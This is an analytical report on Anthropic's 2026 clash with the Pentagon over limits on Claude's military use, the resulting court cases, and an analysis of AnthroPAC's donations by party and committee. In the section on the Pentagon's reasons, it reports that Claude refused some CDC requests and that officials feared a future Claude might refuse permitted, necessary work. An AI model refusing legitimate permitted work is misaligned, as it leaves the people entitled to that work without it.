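The administration did substantial business with Anthropic while its AI czar was attacking the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes these dealings. A Pentagon security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the General Services Administration agreed to make Claude available to all three branches of government. Amodei's politics and the fight over state laws were publicly known by then, so they cannot explain the break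 on their own.

### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

The talks that ended the relationship began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions, which barred the military from using Claude for lethal weapons that operate without a human or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts.

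Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each exception. He thought today's models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets on their own, though he did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. His objection to mass surveillance was more fundamental. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anybody's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully did not reassure Anthropic, because much of the surveillance it feared was legal.

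Both exceptions were contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

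Anthropic and the Pentagon exchanged drafts almost to the end. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the latest wording had made "virtually no progress" and would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will. Amodei later told his staff that the Pentagon had also offered, late in the talks, to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Anthropic kept the phrase, which Amodei considered the only line covering the surveillance he feared most.

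Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" would not dictate how the military fought. He told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same day.

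Several agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, began cutting off Claude within days. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's first argument, as Hegseth wrote, was that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they can't remove Amodei. Congress and the courts already limit surveillance and the use of force. If each supplier adds its own limits, what the military may do depends on which company won the contract. Hegseth also told Amodei that none of the department's many other suppliers had raised these concerns.

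The second argument was about safety. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, made it in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the military would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He called the company hostile because it had insisted on terms stricter than the law and had, in his view, used the press to put pressure on the negotiations.

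Government lawyers and officials could point to some incidents that made these fears more concrete. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of their limits, which is impractical in combat. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers.

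None of this impressed Lin. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The phone call was part of an offer to make exceptions, and no evidence showed that the company had asked for any other say in operations. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about.

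The government's lawyers then relied more on what Anthropic might do in future. Sharon Swingle of the Justice Department warned at a hearing in May of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A company that has added two limits may well add a third, perhaps after the military has built important systems around its product. Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain about what they can count on.

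The government's technical case did not hold up well. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not reach, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, all of which are black boxes to some degree. Michael's emails were also awkward for the government. On 4 March, two days after he described Anthropic as a hostile party, he wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

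The argument about who decides is strong, but it justifies only buying AI from another company. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon was free to switch and offered to help. It takes more to justify a label that Congress created for suppliers an enemy might use for sabotage, and still more to justify cutting Anthropic off from every company that sells to the military. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) denied on the first day that Hegseth had the legal power to cut it off in this way, and Lin later agreed.

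### "We haven't donated to Trump"

On 27 February, within hours of Trump's and Hegseth's posts, Amodei sent the staff a message that explained, in part, why he thought the administration disliked Anthropic. The Information published it on 4 March. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, the first of the "real reasons" he gave was that "we haven't donated to Trump (while OpenAI/Greg have donated a lot)". He was referring to Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to MAGA Inc.

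Donations were the first item on Amodei's list. He also wrote that Anthropic had not given Trump "dictator-style praise", had supported AI regulation, had been honest about job losses and had kept to its red lines. In much of the rest of the message, he attacked OpenAI, describing its safeguards for the Pentagon as mostly theatre.

The day after the message leaked, Amodei (2026) apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He said that Anthropic had not leaked it, that he had written it on a difficult day and that it was out of date. He added, "It does not reflect my careful or considered views." The statement doesn't mention donations, so he neither repeated nor specifically withdrew that part of his theory.

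The Information saw signs that Anthropic had been trying to negotiate a compromise until the leak, and Amodei said in his apology that talks had been productive over the previous few days. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael responded by announcing that there was no active negotiation. The leaked message cannot have caused the designation, because Hegseth had signed it the day before the message became public, although some of the government's court filings suggested otherwise.

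The evidence for Amodei's theory is weak. Anthropic had not donated to Trump by July 2025 either, yet the Pentagon offered it up to $200 million that month. By February, however, Anthropic had turned down a contract term and argued about it in public. Brockman's money may have helped OpenAI get a friendlier hearing, but it isn't needed to explain why the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic.

For AnthroPAC, it matters more that Amodei believed the theory, at least that evening, five weeks before his company registered the PAC. The doubters could fairly quote the message as evidence of contempt for Trump, but it also shows that Amodei thought donations bought goodwill in Washington and that his company was suffering for not having made any. He listed the lack of donations alongside his red lines, apparently with some pride, so he may not have been planning to start donating. Still, a PAC that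 gives to Republicans is an obvious remedy for the problem he described, even if cheques of $3,500 are small next to Brockman's $25 million.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws. A law passed in 2010 lets the defence secretary exclude risky suppliers from national security systems. Anthropic's suit before Lin in San Francisco challenged the use of that law, as well as Trump's order and Hegseth's ban. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives the government similar powers, but challenges to its use go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

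| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law until the case was over |
| 8 April | Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

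Lin concluded in August that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A company making that claim must show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can still win if it proves that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

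The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. They pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the dispute began only when it rejected the contract. Lin replied that the two limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company high security clearances. Nobody had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei publicly refused, and they explicitly attacked the company's attitude and ideology.

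The appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the military. In April, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the supply of AI during a war, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for seeing a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

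Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes him as finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design a future Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and permitted. This fear does not depend on a secret switch inside Claude, and it is harder to dismiss than the one about remote control because a developer does decide how to train its next model. The majority also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), so the two courts reached opposite conclusions about motive.

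The judges split only partly along the party lines of the presidents who appointed them. Trump appointed both judges in the majority and Joe Biden appointed Lin, but another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, appointed Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenter in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had already been scathing about Hegseth's decision at the May hearing.

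Both rulings can stand for now. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, but agencies may not enforce Trump's order against Anthropic, and military suppliers may do other business with the company. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The legal database Clearinghouse listed the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, as still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

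### Better relations outside the Pentagon

Relations with the rest of the government improved sooner. On 7 April, four days after it registered AnthroPAC, Anthropic announced a project to use Mythos, a powerful new model, to defend computer systems against attack. It had briefed senior officials in several agencies beforehand, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" on Mythos with senior White House officials. Anthropic called the talks productive and constructive.

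At about the same time, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the White House budget office began drawing up rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency started to deploy it. The National Security Agency, which is part of Hegseth's Pentagon, was reportedly adopting the new Anthropic model while his lawyers told judges that the company's products endangered national security.

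The improvement was not steady. The government later used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company settled that dispute on 30 June, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026). In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

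Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to want the dispute to end. It told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred alarmed business customers had contacted it. Reuters reported that by September the company was also complaining of damage to its reputation ahead of its planned initial public offering.

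Anthropic's investors had been pressing for a settlement since the first week. They contacted people they knew in the Trump administration, and one person involved blamed "an ego and diplomacy problem". But Amodei could not simply give in. His stand had sent Claude to the top of Apple's list of free apps, and giving in would have alienated many of the customers and employees who admired him for it. Employees were also the only people who could fund AnthroPAC.

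### What each motive predicts

AnthroPAC's donations were too small to punish Republicans effectively, and an employee who wanted to defeat them could do far more through a Democratic super PAC. Small donations were better suited to gaining access to politicians, which suggests that this was their main purpose. But donors and boards do not always choose the most effective way to achieve their goals, so the choice of recipients is better evidence of the PAC's purpose.

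| | To help Democrats win | To win friends in power |
|---|---|---|
| Main recipients | Democratic challengers and party committees | Sitting members of both parties, especially Republican leaders and committee chairs |
| Kind of seat | Close races | Mostly safe seats |
| Timing | Late summer and autumn, when campaigns need money most | Early and regular, with more for Democrats as they look likelier to win |
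| When relations improve | The motive weakens | More Republicans feel able to accept |

The dispute adds more specific targets to the second column. No PAC can donate to a defence secretary, but Congress funds his department and writes the laws he used. The 2010 law also requires him to notify certain congressional committees when he excludes a supplier, and Hegseth sent them letters about Anthropic in March. A PAC that wanted help with the Pentagon would therefore favour members of the armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees. A PAC that wanted revenge would focus more on races a Republican could lose.

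Anthropic also had possible allies on the right. Clearinghouse's list of those who filed briefs on Anthropic's side in Washington includes the libertarian Cato Institute, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union and retired military officers. Conservatives who dislike government coercion of business had reason to be uneasy about what Hegseth did, whatever they thought of Anthropic's politics. AnthroPAC could have looked for such Republicans in Congress without rewarding anyone who had cheered the designation, and its donors would probably have minded those cheques less.

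The share of money going to each party is not enough to show whether AnthroPAC is motivated by partisanship or by a desire for influence. For much of 2026, forecasters expected Democrats to take the House, so a company seeking influence in 2027 would have started giving to the Democrats likely to run House committees. Donations to Democrats are evidence of partisanship mainly when they go to challengers in close races, because a donation to a senior Democrat in a safe seat is at least as consistent with seeking influence.

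Either partisanship or policy interests could explain some donations. Coons (2026), in *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, sided with Anthropic on the day of the designation and called its two limits "commonsense policies". Chris Coons is a Democrat, so a donation to him could look like a reward for attacking Trump. But he is also the senior Democrat on the Senate panel that sets the Pentagon's budget, and he works with Republicans on keeping AI chips out of China, so a lobbyist with no party preference would still consider him a high priority.

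AnthroPAC's motive is also hard to infer from its registration date. Anthropic filed the form eight days after its first victory in court and two weeks before the White House talks, so it could have been preparing either to fight or to make peace. It may also have been following the election calendar, since a PAC had to register by early May to get the higher donation limit before 3 November. The timing of later donations is better evidence. If anger from February drove the giving, it should have peaked in spring and again after the September ruling. If the aim was access, Republicans should have received more as the White House became friendlier to the company, particularly after 30 June.

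AnthroPAC's donations are an imperfect test of its promise to fund both parties, because candidates can refuse its money. Some Republicans may have done so while the president was calling Anthropic a radical left company, which would make the PAC's giving look more Democratic than it intended. FEC records would not show these refusals, because PACs report the donations they make but not the offers that candidates turn down.

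## What AnthroPAC gave in 2026

By mid-October AnthroPAC had given $104,000 to 43 Republicans and $94,250 to 38 Democrats. Republicans received 52.5 percent of the $198,250 that went directly to candidates. The split was about even when the PAC's gifts to party committees and other PACs are included.

AnthroPAC gave nothing to Alex Bores, Scott Wiener or Manny Rutinel, the staff's three favourite candidates, although a reporter had joked in April that a maximum gift to Bores would soon follow. It also gave nothing to the other four candidates for Congress who, according to Transformer's tracker, had received money from Anthropic's employees. Bores had lost his primary six days before the first gifts with a known date. But Wiener's contest in California ran until November, and Valerie Foushee, one of the other four, was a sitting congresswoman, so timing does not explain why the PAC gave them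 nothing.

### Where the money came from

In late May, Transformer reported that AnthroPAC had raised $119,019 and had not yet picked any candidates. By 14 October it had raised $403,937 and spent $321,669, which left $82,268 in the bank.

About 50 employees gave the yearly maximum of $5,000, supplying more than 60 percent of the money. Another two dozen had made five payments of $416 each by October, probably through monthly payroll deductions, since $416 is about a twelfth of the maximum. *Anthropic*, the page on the company in Transformer's tracker, lists at least a dozen of the company's public policy staff among the donors. They would benefit most directly from a PAC that helped them get meetings.

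Three of the founders also gave to AnthroPAC. Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark, whose essay provoked David Sacks in 2025, each gave $5,000, and Jared Kaplan was giving monthly. Neither Dario Amodei nor Tom Brown gave it more than $1,000, though both made far larger political gifts elsewhere in 2026.

### When it went out

The tracker gives dates for AnthroPAC's gifts to committees but not for its gifts to candidates. The earliest dated gifts were made on 29 June, when the PAC gave $15,000 to the committee that works to elect House Republicans, $20,000 to four groups supporting Democrats, and $2,500 to a small leadership PAC.

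AnthroPAC gave nothing in the spring, when the quarrel with the Trump administration was at its worst. This timing is evidence against anger as the motive, though a new PAC also needs time to raise money and choose recipients.

AnthroPAC gave $15,000 to the House Democrats' campaign committee on 25 September, the day the appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic. The timing looks suspicious but is more likely a coincidence than a reprisal. The House Republicans' committee had received the same amount in June, and the PAC also gave $5,000 to the House Conservatives Fund on the day of the ruling. Anthropic was also on better terms with the president by then, and Shultz notes that Trump said in October that he liked Amodei.

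The money shifted slightly towards Republicans over the summer. Of the money given to committees with a clear party, Republicans received 43 percent on 29 June and 50 percent afterwards. The shift is consistent with more Republicans being willing to take the money as relations improved, but a single $15,000 gift could have reversed it.

These figures stop in mid-October. AnthroPAC's gifts to candidates and committees on the tracker total $321,750, only $81 more than the PAC had reported spending by 14 October, so the lists are almost certainly complete up to that date and include nothing later. The next report, due on 3 December, covers 15 October to 23 November. AnthroPAC still had $82,268 in the bank, which could have changed the balance in that period. Spending it all on Democratic candidates would have lowered the Republican share of direct gifts to 37 percent, and spending it all on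 Republicans would have raised it to 66 percent.

### Party committees and other PACs

Each party has one committee for House campaigns and one for Senate campaigns. AnthroPAC gave $15,000 to each of the four. A board that secretly wanted to help Democrats could have given their two committees almost three times as much under the higher limit for new PACs.

| AnthroPAC's gifts | Republican | Democratic | Party uncertain |
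|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | $104,000 | $94,250 | – |
| Four congressional campaign committees | $30,000 | $30,000 | – |
| Caucus groups, leadership PACs and similar | $20,500 | $25,000 | $18,000 |
| Total | $154,500 | $149,250 | $18,000 |

The $25,000 for Democrats in the third row was made up of five gifts of $5,000. Three went to PACs tied to the Black, Hispanic and Asian American members of Congress, one to the PAC of the centrist New Democrat Coalition, and one to Elect Democratic Women.

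On the Republican side, AnthroPAC gave $5,000 to the House Conservatives Fund. The rest went to committees linked to individual politicians: $7,000 to the leadership PAC of Representative Vince Fong of California, $3,500 each to committees for Senator Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Representative Laurel Lee of Florida, and $1,500 to In The Arena PAC. Legis1, a political data service, links In The Arena to Representative French Hill of Arkansas, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee.

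Six smaller PACs, including Spike PAC and Winning for America PAC, received the remaining $18,000. It is less certain which party they support, but the overall split is close to even either way. Republicans received 54 percent of everything AnthroPAC gave if all six are Republican, and 48 percent if all six are Democratic.

Some of this money will have gone on to candidates AnthroPAC did not choose. Legis1 found that the House Conservatives Fund, for example, had raised nearly $1.17 million by the end of July and reported donations to 30 committees, giving the most to Andy Barr of Kentucky. AnthroPAC's $5,000 would have made little difference to a fund that size, but it did help pay for Republican campaigns.

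### Other ways of measuring the balance

Equal totals for the two parties could still hide a bias, for instance if one received many token cheques and the other a few large ones. The table breaks down the gifts to candidates, counting each person under the seat they held when they received the money.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 43 | 38 |
| Average per recipient | $2,419 | $2,480 |
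| Recipients of $3,500 or more | 11 | 15 |
| House members | 29, receiving $66,500 | 23, receiving $44,750 |
| Senators | 14, receiving $37,500 | 15, receiving $49,500 |
| Senators not facing election in 2026 | 7, receiving $17,500 | 11, receiving $37,500 |

The two parties' averages are within 3 percent of each other, and the median recipient in each party got $2,500. Democrats did better at the top of the list, where 15 of them received $3,500. They also received 57 percent of the money for senators, while Republicans received 60 percent of the money for House members.

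Eleven of the 15 Democratic senators who received AnthroPAC money were not on the ballot in 2026, so the gifts to senators would have been a strange way to help Democrats win that year. Chuck Schumer, Patty Murray and Mark Kelly each received $3,500 with two years left in their terms, and Adam Schiff and Maria Cantwell received the same with four years left. In all, 18 senators who did not face voters that year received a total of $55,000, more than a quarter of AnthroPAC's direct gifts. Excluding those gifts raises the Republican share to 60 percent.

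James Risch, an Idaho Republican who chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, received the most of any candidate, $7,500. A new PAC can give a candidate at most $7,000 for the primary and general elections together. AnthroPAC may have given Risch part of the money after 3 October, when its limit rose, or the tracker may have combined gifts to more than one of his committees. If the PAC did exceed the limit, it is unlikely to be penalised quickly, because the FEC needs four commissioners to act and, as Shultz points out, four of its six seats are vacant.

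### Incumbents in safe seats

AnthroPAC does not seem to have supported any challengers. Eighty of its 81 recipients were members of Congress. The other, Mike Rogers, could be either the Alabama congressman who chairs the House Armed Services Committee or a Republican of the same name who ran for the Senate in Michigan. The congressman is much more likely, since AnthroPAC also gave to the committee's senior Democrat and several of its other members.

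Few recipients were in much danger of losing. Seven House Democrats who received money represented districts that Republicans had a realistic chance of winning: Marcy Kaptur, Derek Tran, Kristen McDonald Rivet, Henry Cuellar, Vicente Gonzalez, Don Davis and Gabe Vasquez. They received $1,250 or $1,500 each, $9,750 in total. These cheques were among the smallest AnthroPAC wrote to Democrats, and each was less than half of what Schumer received for an election two years away. Three Republicans in close contests, Tom Barrett of Michigan, Zach Nunn of Iowa and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, received $2,500 each.

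Which seats belong in this group is debatable, but changing a few would not alter the pattern. AnthroPAC gave less to Democrats in close races than to Democrats in safe seats or Republicans in close races. The $30,000 it gave the two Democratic campaign committees probably went mostly to competitive races, but so did the $30,000 it gave the Republican committees.

### Committees that matter to Anthropic

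In five important committees, AnthroPAC gave to both the Republican chair and the most senior Democrat.

| Committee | Republican chair | Senior Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Brett Guthrie, $3,500 | Frank Pallone, $2,500 |
| House Armed Services | Mike Rogers, $2,500 | Adam Smith, $2,000 |
| House Foreign Affairs | Brian Mast, $2,500 | Gregory Meeks, $2,500 |
| House Intelligence | Rick Crawford, $1,000 | Jim Himes, $2,000 |
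| Senate Intelligence | Tom Cotton, $2,500 | Mark Warner, $2,500 |

The Republicans in this table received $12,000 and the Democrats $11,500. All five committees dealt with matters that affected Anthropic. Energy and Commerce handles most technology law in the House, and Foreign Affairs is responsible for export controls. The armed services and intelligence committees oversee the Pentagon and the spy agencies, which had been arguing over whether to use Claude.

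The PAC focused even more on the Senate Armed Services Committee. At least ten of the 29 senators on the list sit on it, seven Republicans and three Democrats, including its senior Democrat, Jack Reed. The PAC also gave to Chris Coons and Patty Murray, who help write the Pentagon's budget. These are much the same people a company would choose if it were trying to get off a Pentagon blacklist.

AnthroPAC also gave to party leaders in the House. Tom Emmer and Katherine Clark, the whips, who round up their parties' votes, each received $3,500. So did Pete Aguilar, who chairs the House Democrats' caucus. Lisa McClain, his Republican counterpart, received only $1,000. House Speaker Mike Johnson, his deputy Steve Scalise, Senate majority leader John Thune and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, who are all more senior, were not among the recipients.

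In April the Washington Examiner reported that AnthroPAC would support candidates who "align with Anthropic's interests" on AI policy. Several of the Republicans fit that description. Cotton, Mast, Bill Huizenga, Jim Banks and Pete Ricketts have all sponsored bills to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Ricketts received $2,000 from AnthroPAC, although the tracker shows no personal donations to him from Anthropic's staff.

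Other recipients don't fit this pattern well. Guthrie's committee wrote the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws that Amodei opposed in 2025, and Jay Obernolte, who received $3,500, has worked on a federal law to override state rules. Josh Hawley, one of the Senate's firmest Republican supporters of mandatory testing for AI models, is not on the list, although Richard Blumenthal, his Democratic partner on a testing bill, received $3,500. Hawley may have refused the money, or AnthroPAC may never have offered it. Either way, holding a powerful position seems to have mattered at least as much as agreeing with Anthropic.

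AnthroPAC was also willing to fund politicians whom some older technology PACs had ruled out. At least ten of the Republicans it supported, including Banks, Ted Budd and Rick Scott, had voted against certifying Joe Biden's victory. In 2022, Microsoft withheld support from politicians who had voted that way. Most of AnthroPAC's donors probably would not have chosen to fund these three themselves.

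### Compared with the forecasts

In the most precise report in April, Bloomberg Government wrote that the PAC "will donate to candidates from both parties". The PAC's donations have been split much more evenly between the parties than that wording required.

Republicans received $104,000 of the $198,250 AnthroPAC gave, far more than forecasts based on earlier donations suggested. If AnthroPAC had divided its money the way Breitbart said Anthropic's employees divided their own donations, Republicans would have received at most about $36,000. Under the 99.8 percent figure, they would have received about $400, less than AnthroPAC's smallest gift.

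The research on corporate PACs was a better guide. Adjusted for a liberal staff, it suggested that Republicans would get 40 to 50 percent, and they got 52.5 percent. That is slightly above the range but well below the 65 percent that corporate PACs as a whole gave Republicans in 2005–06. Anthropic's donors may have pulled the PAC towards Democrats, or its board may have decided that a company accused of partisanship should aim for an even split. The PAC gave the same amount to each of the four campaign committees, which suggests that the balance was deliberate.

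Refusals could have skewed the split between the parties in either direction. Dozens of Democrats in Congress refuse corporate PAC money on principle, which pushes every company's PAC towards Republicans, while the president's hostility to Anthropic may have led some Republicans to refuse AnthroPAC's money.

### The critics since then

Sacks, Katie Miller, Alex Bruesewitz and Jordan Schachtel, the four named people who doubted or mocked the PAC in April, are not known to have commented on its gifts since the FEC published them. Conservatives have continued to criticize Anthropic's political money, mostly without mentioning AnthroPAC. The New York Post column that repeated the 99.8 percent figure appeared in November, months after AnthroPAC began giving to Republicans.

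Another complaint, that Anthropic has too much influence, is now getting more attention. *Does Anthropic 'Own the Senate'?* (Becker, 2026), an article for the conservative site RedState, connects "AI dark money" with policy on national security and chip exports. A company that gave to both parties would be more open to this complaint than one that gave only to Democrats.

AnthroPAC is poor evidence for that charge. "Dark money" usually means political spending by groups that don't have to name their donors, which fits Public First Action but not AnthroPAC. AnthroPAC gave $87,000 to 29 senators, an average of $3,000 each, and several of them raise millions of dollars for a campaign. If Anthropic has unusual influence in the Senate, its lobbyists and its importance to the AI industry are more plausible explanations.

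### AnthroPAC beside the other channels

A doubter could accept everything above and still object that AnthroPAC is too small to matter. The table compares its gifts with the other money linked to Anthropic. Adding the rows together would count some money twice, because the Public First network's spending includes some of the employees' gifts.

| Channel | Amount | Who decides | Party direction |
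|---|---|---|---|
| AnthroPAC to candidates | $198,250 | The PAC's board | 52.5% Republican |
| AnthroPAC to other committees | $123,500 | The PAC's board | Roughly even |
| Employees' personal gifts in 2025–26, where known | About $5.7 million | Each employee | 93% Democratic |
| Anthropic to Public First Action | $40 million | Company leaders | None, since the money may not be used in elections |
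| Public First network's spending on federal races | $26.4 million | The network's leaders | 70% on the Democratic side, mostly for Bores |
| Anthropic to California's Democratic Party and its candidates | About $950,000 | Company leaders | Democratic |
| Anthropic's federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | $3.57 million | Company leaders | Both parties, split unknown |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Reed Hastings, earlier campaigns | $130 million, by Breitbart's count | The two donors | Almost entirely Democratic |

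The objection is right about the scale. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported in July that Amodei had personally given to the Public First super PAC. His gift was five times as large as all of AnthroPAC's gifts to candidates combined. Democrats received 93 percent of employees' personal donations, and including everything AnthroPAC gave lowers their share only to 91 percent. Someone who cares about which party gains most from the wealth of Anthropic's staff can reasonably ignore the PAC.

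AnthroPAC is still relevant to what the company is trying to do, because the table's column on who decides matters more for that question. AnthroPAC is the only channel in the table through which a body set up by Anthropic chooses among candidates for Congress. The nearest equivalent is the California gifts, which went to Democrats in a state that Democrats control. AnthroPAC gave to both parties in a Congress that Republicans controlled narrowly. Both patterns are what one would expect from a company that gives to whoever holds power.

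A harsher criticism, unrelated to party, is that giving to both sides may be a way of buying access to both. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, which covered Anthropic's lobbying in 2025, described the company as eager "to pay Republicans and Democrats alike to win over those in power". Anthropic's lobbying spending grew from $180,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025. AnthroPAC's list of recipients fits that description well, since it includes many committee chairs and senators with years left in office.

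Campaign finance reformers particularly object to gifts to leadership PACs, because a donor who has given the legal maximum to a politician's campaign can give again through the politician's leadership PAC. According to Legis1, the reform group Issue One regards leadership PACs as a way to evade contribution limits and buy access. In The Arena PAC has attracted this criticism because many of its donors have a financial interest in the decisions of Hill's committee. AnthroPAC gave at most about $30,000 to leadership PACs. Fong, Capito and Hill are not on its list of candidates, so it did not use their leadership PACs to give to them twice. But a reformer would still object to a company's PAC giving money to a politician whose committee can affect the company's business.

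Anthropic says it wants good AI policy, and a company that sincerely wanted that would also need to speak to these lawmakers. The donations therefore don't show whether Anthropic wants to be heard on AI safety or to win contracts. They are much better evidence against the narrower claim that AnthroPAC exists to help Democrats.

This evidence comes from one campaign, and the dated gifts span less than four months. Democrats will hold the House from January 2027, so a PAC seeking access can be expected to give them more in the next campaign, as corporate PACs did after Democrats won Congress in 2006. A PAC whose board secretly preferred Democrats would also give them more, so a shift towards Democrats in 2027 will be hard to interpret on its own. Whether AnthroPAC keeps giving to Guthrie, Mast and Rogers after they lose their chairmanships will be more informative.
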